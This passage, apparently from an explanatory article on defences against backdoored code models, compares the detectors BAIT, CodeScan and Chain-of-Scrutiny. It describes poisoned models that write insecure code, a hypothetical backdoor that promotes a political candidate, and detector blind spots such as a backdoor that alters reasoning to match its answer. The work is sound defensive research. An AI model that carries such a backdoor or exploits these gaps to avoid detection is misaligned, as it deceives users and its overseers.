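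BAIT also raised false alarms because ordinary code is repetitive. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt, so the link between one token and the next is strong even though no attacker planted it. On several models, BAIT's F1 score, which falls with both missed backdoors and false alarms, was close to zero.

Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code instead of its exact wording. Like BAIT, it adds each possible first token to a set of clean prompts. It then converts the model's answers into syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit together, and removes superficial differences such as names. If the same structure keeps appearing, another language model checks it for the security flaw. This check prevents a false alarm over the list of months, which is repetitive but harmless.

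CodeScan classified more than 97% of 117 models correctly, across four kinds of attack and three kinds of flaw. It also works on poisoned models that write the insecure code whenever a suitable task comes up. Trigger inversion cannot detect these models because they have no trigger.

With CodeScan, the defender must decide in advance which flaws to look for and provide suitable prompts for each. This restores a short list of targets, similar to a classifier's labels, but the list may be incomplete, and CodeScan is not designed to find new kinds of flaw. Yan and colleagues argue that defenders usually concentrate on a few serious, well-understood flaws, and that attackers tend to use established ones too.

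The approach is harder to extend to other behaviours. A backdoored model might recommend a political candidate whenever the user mentions a certain background, with new arguments each time. These answers have no syntax tree, and two arguments for the same candidate may not share any words or structure. The defender would also have to think of testing for that candidate.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, a defence from 2025 that compares a model's reasoning with its final answer and treats a conflict between them as a sign of a backdoor. The method does not assume a fixed text, and it needs neither the weights nor the training data. But it works while the model is in use, and a conflict can appear only when an input contains the trigger, so it can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor. It may also miss a backdoor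 that alters the reasoning to match the answer.
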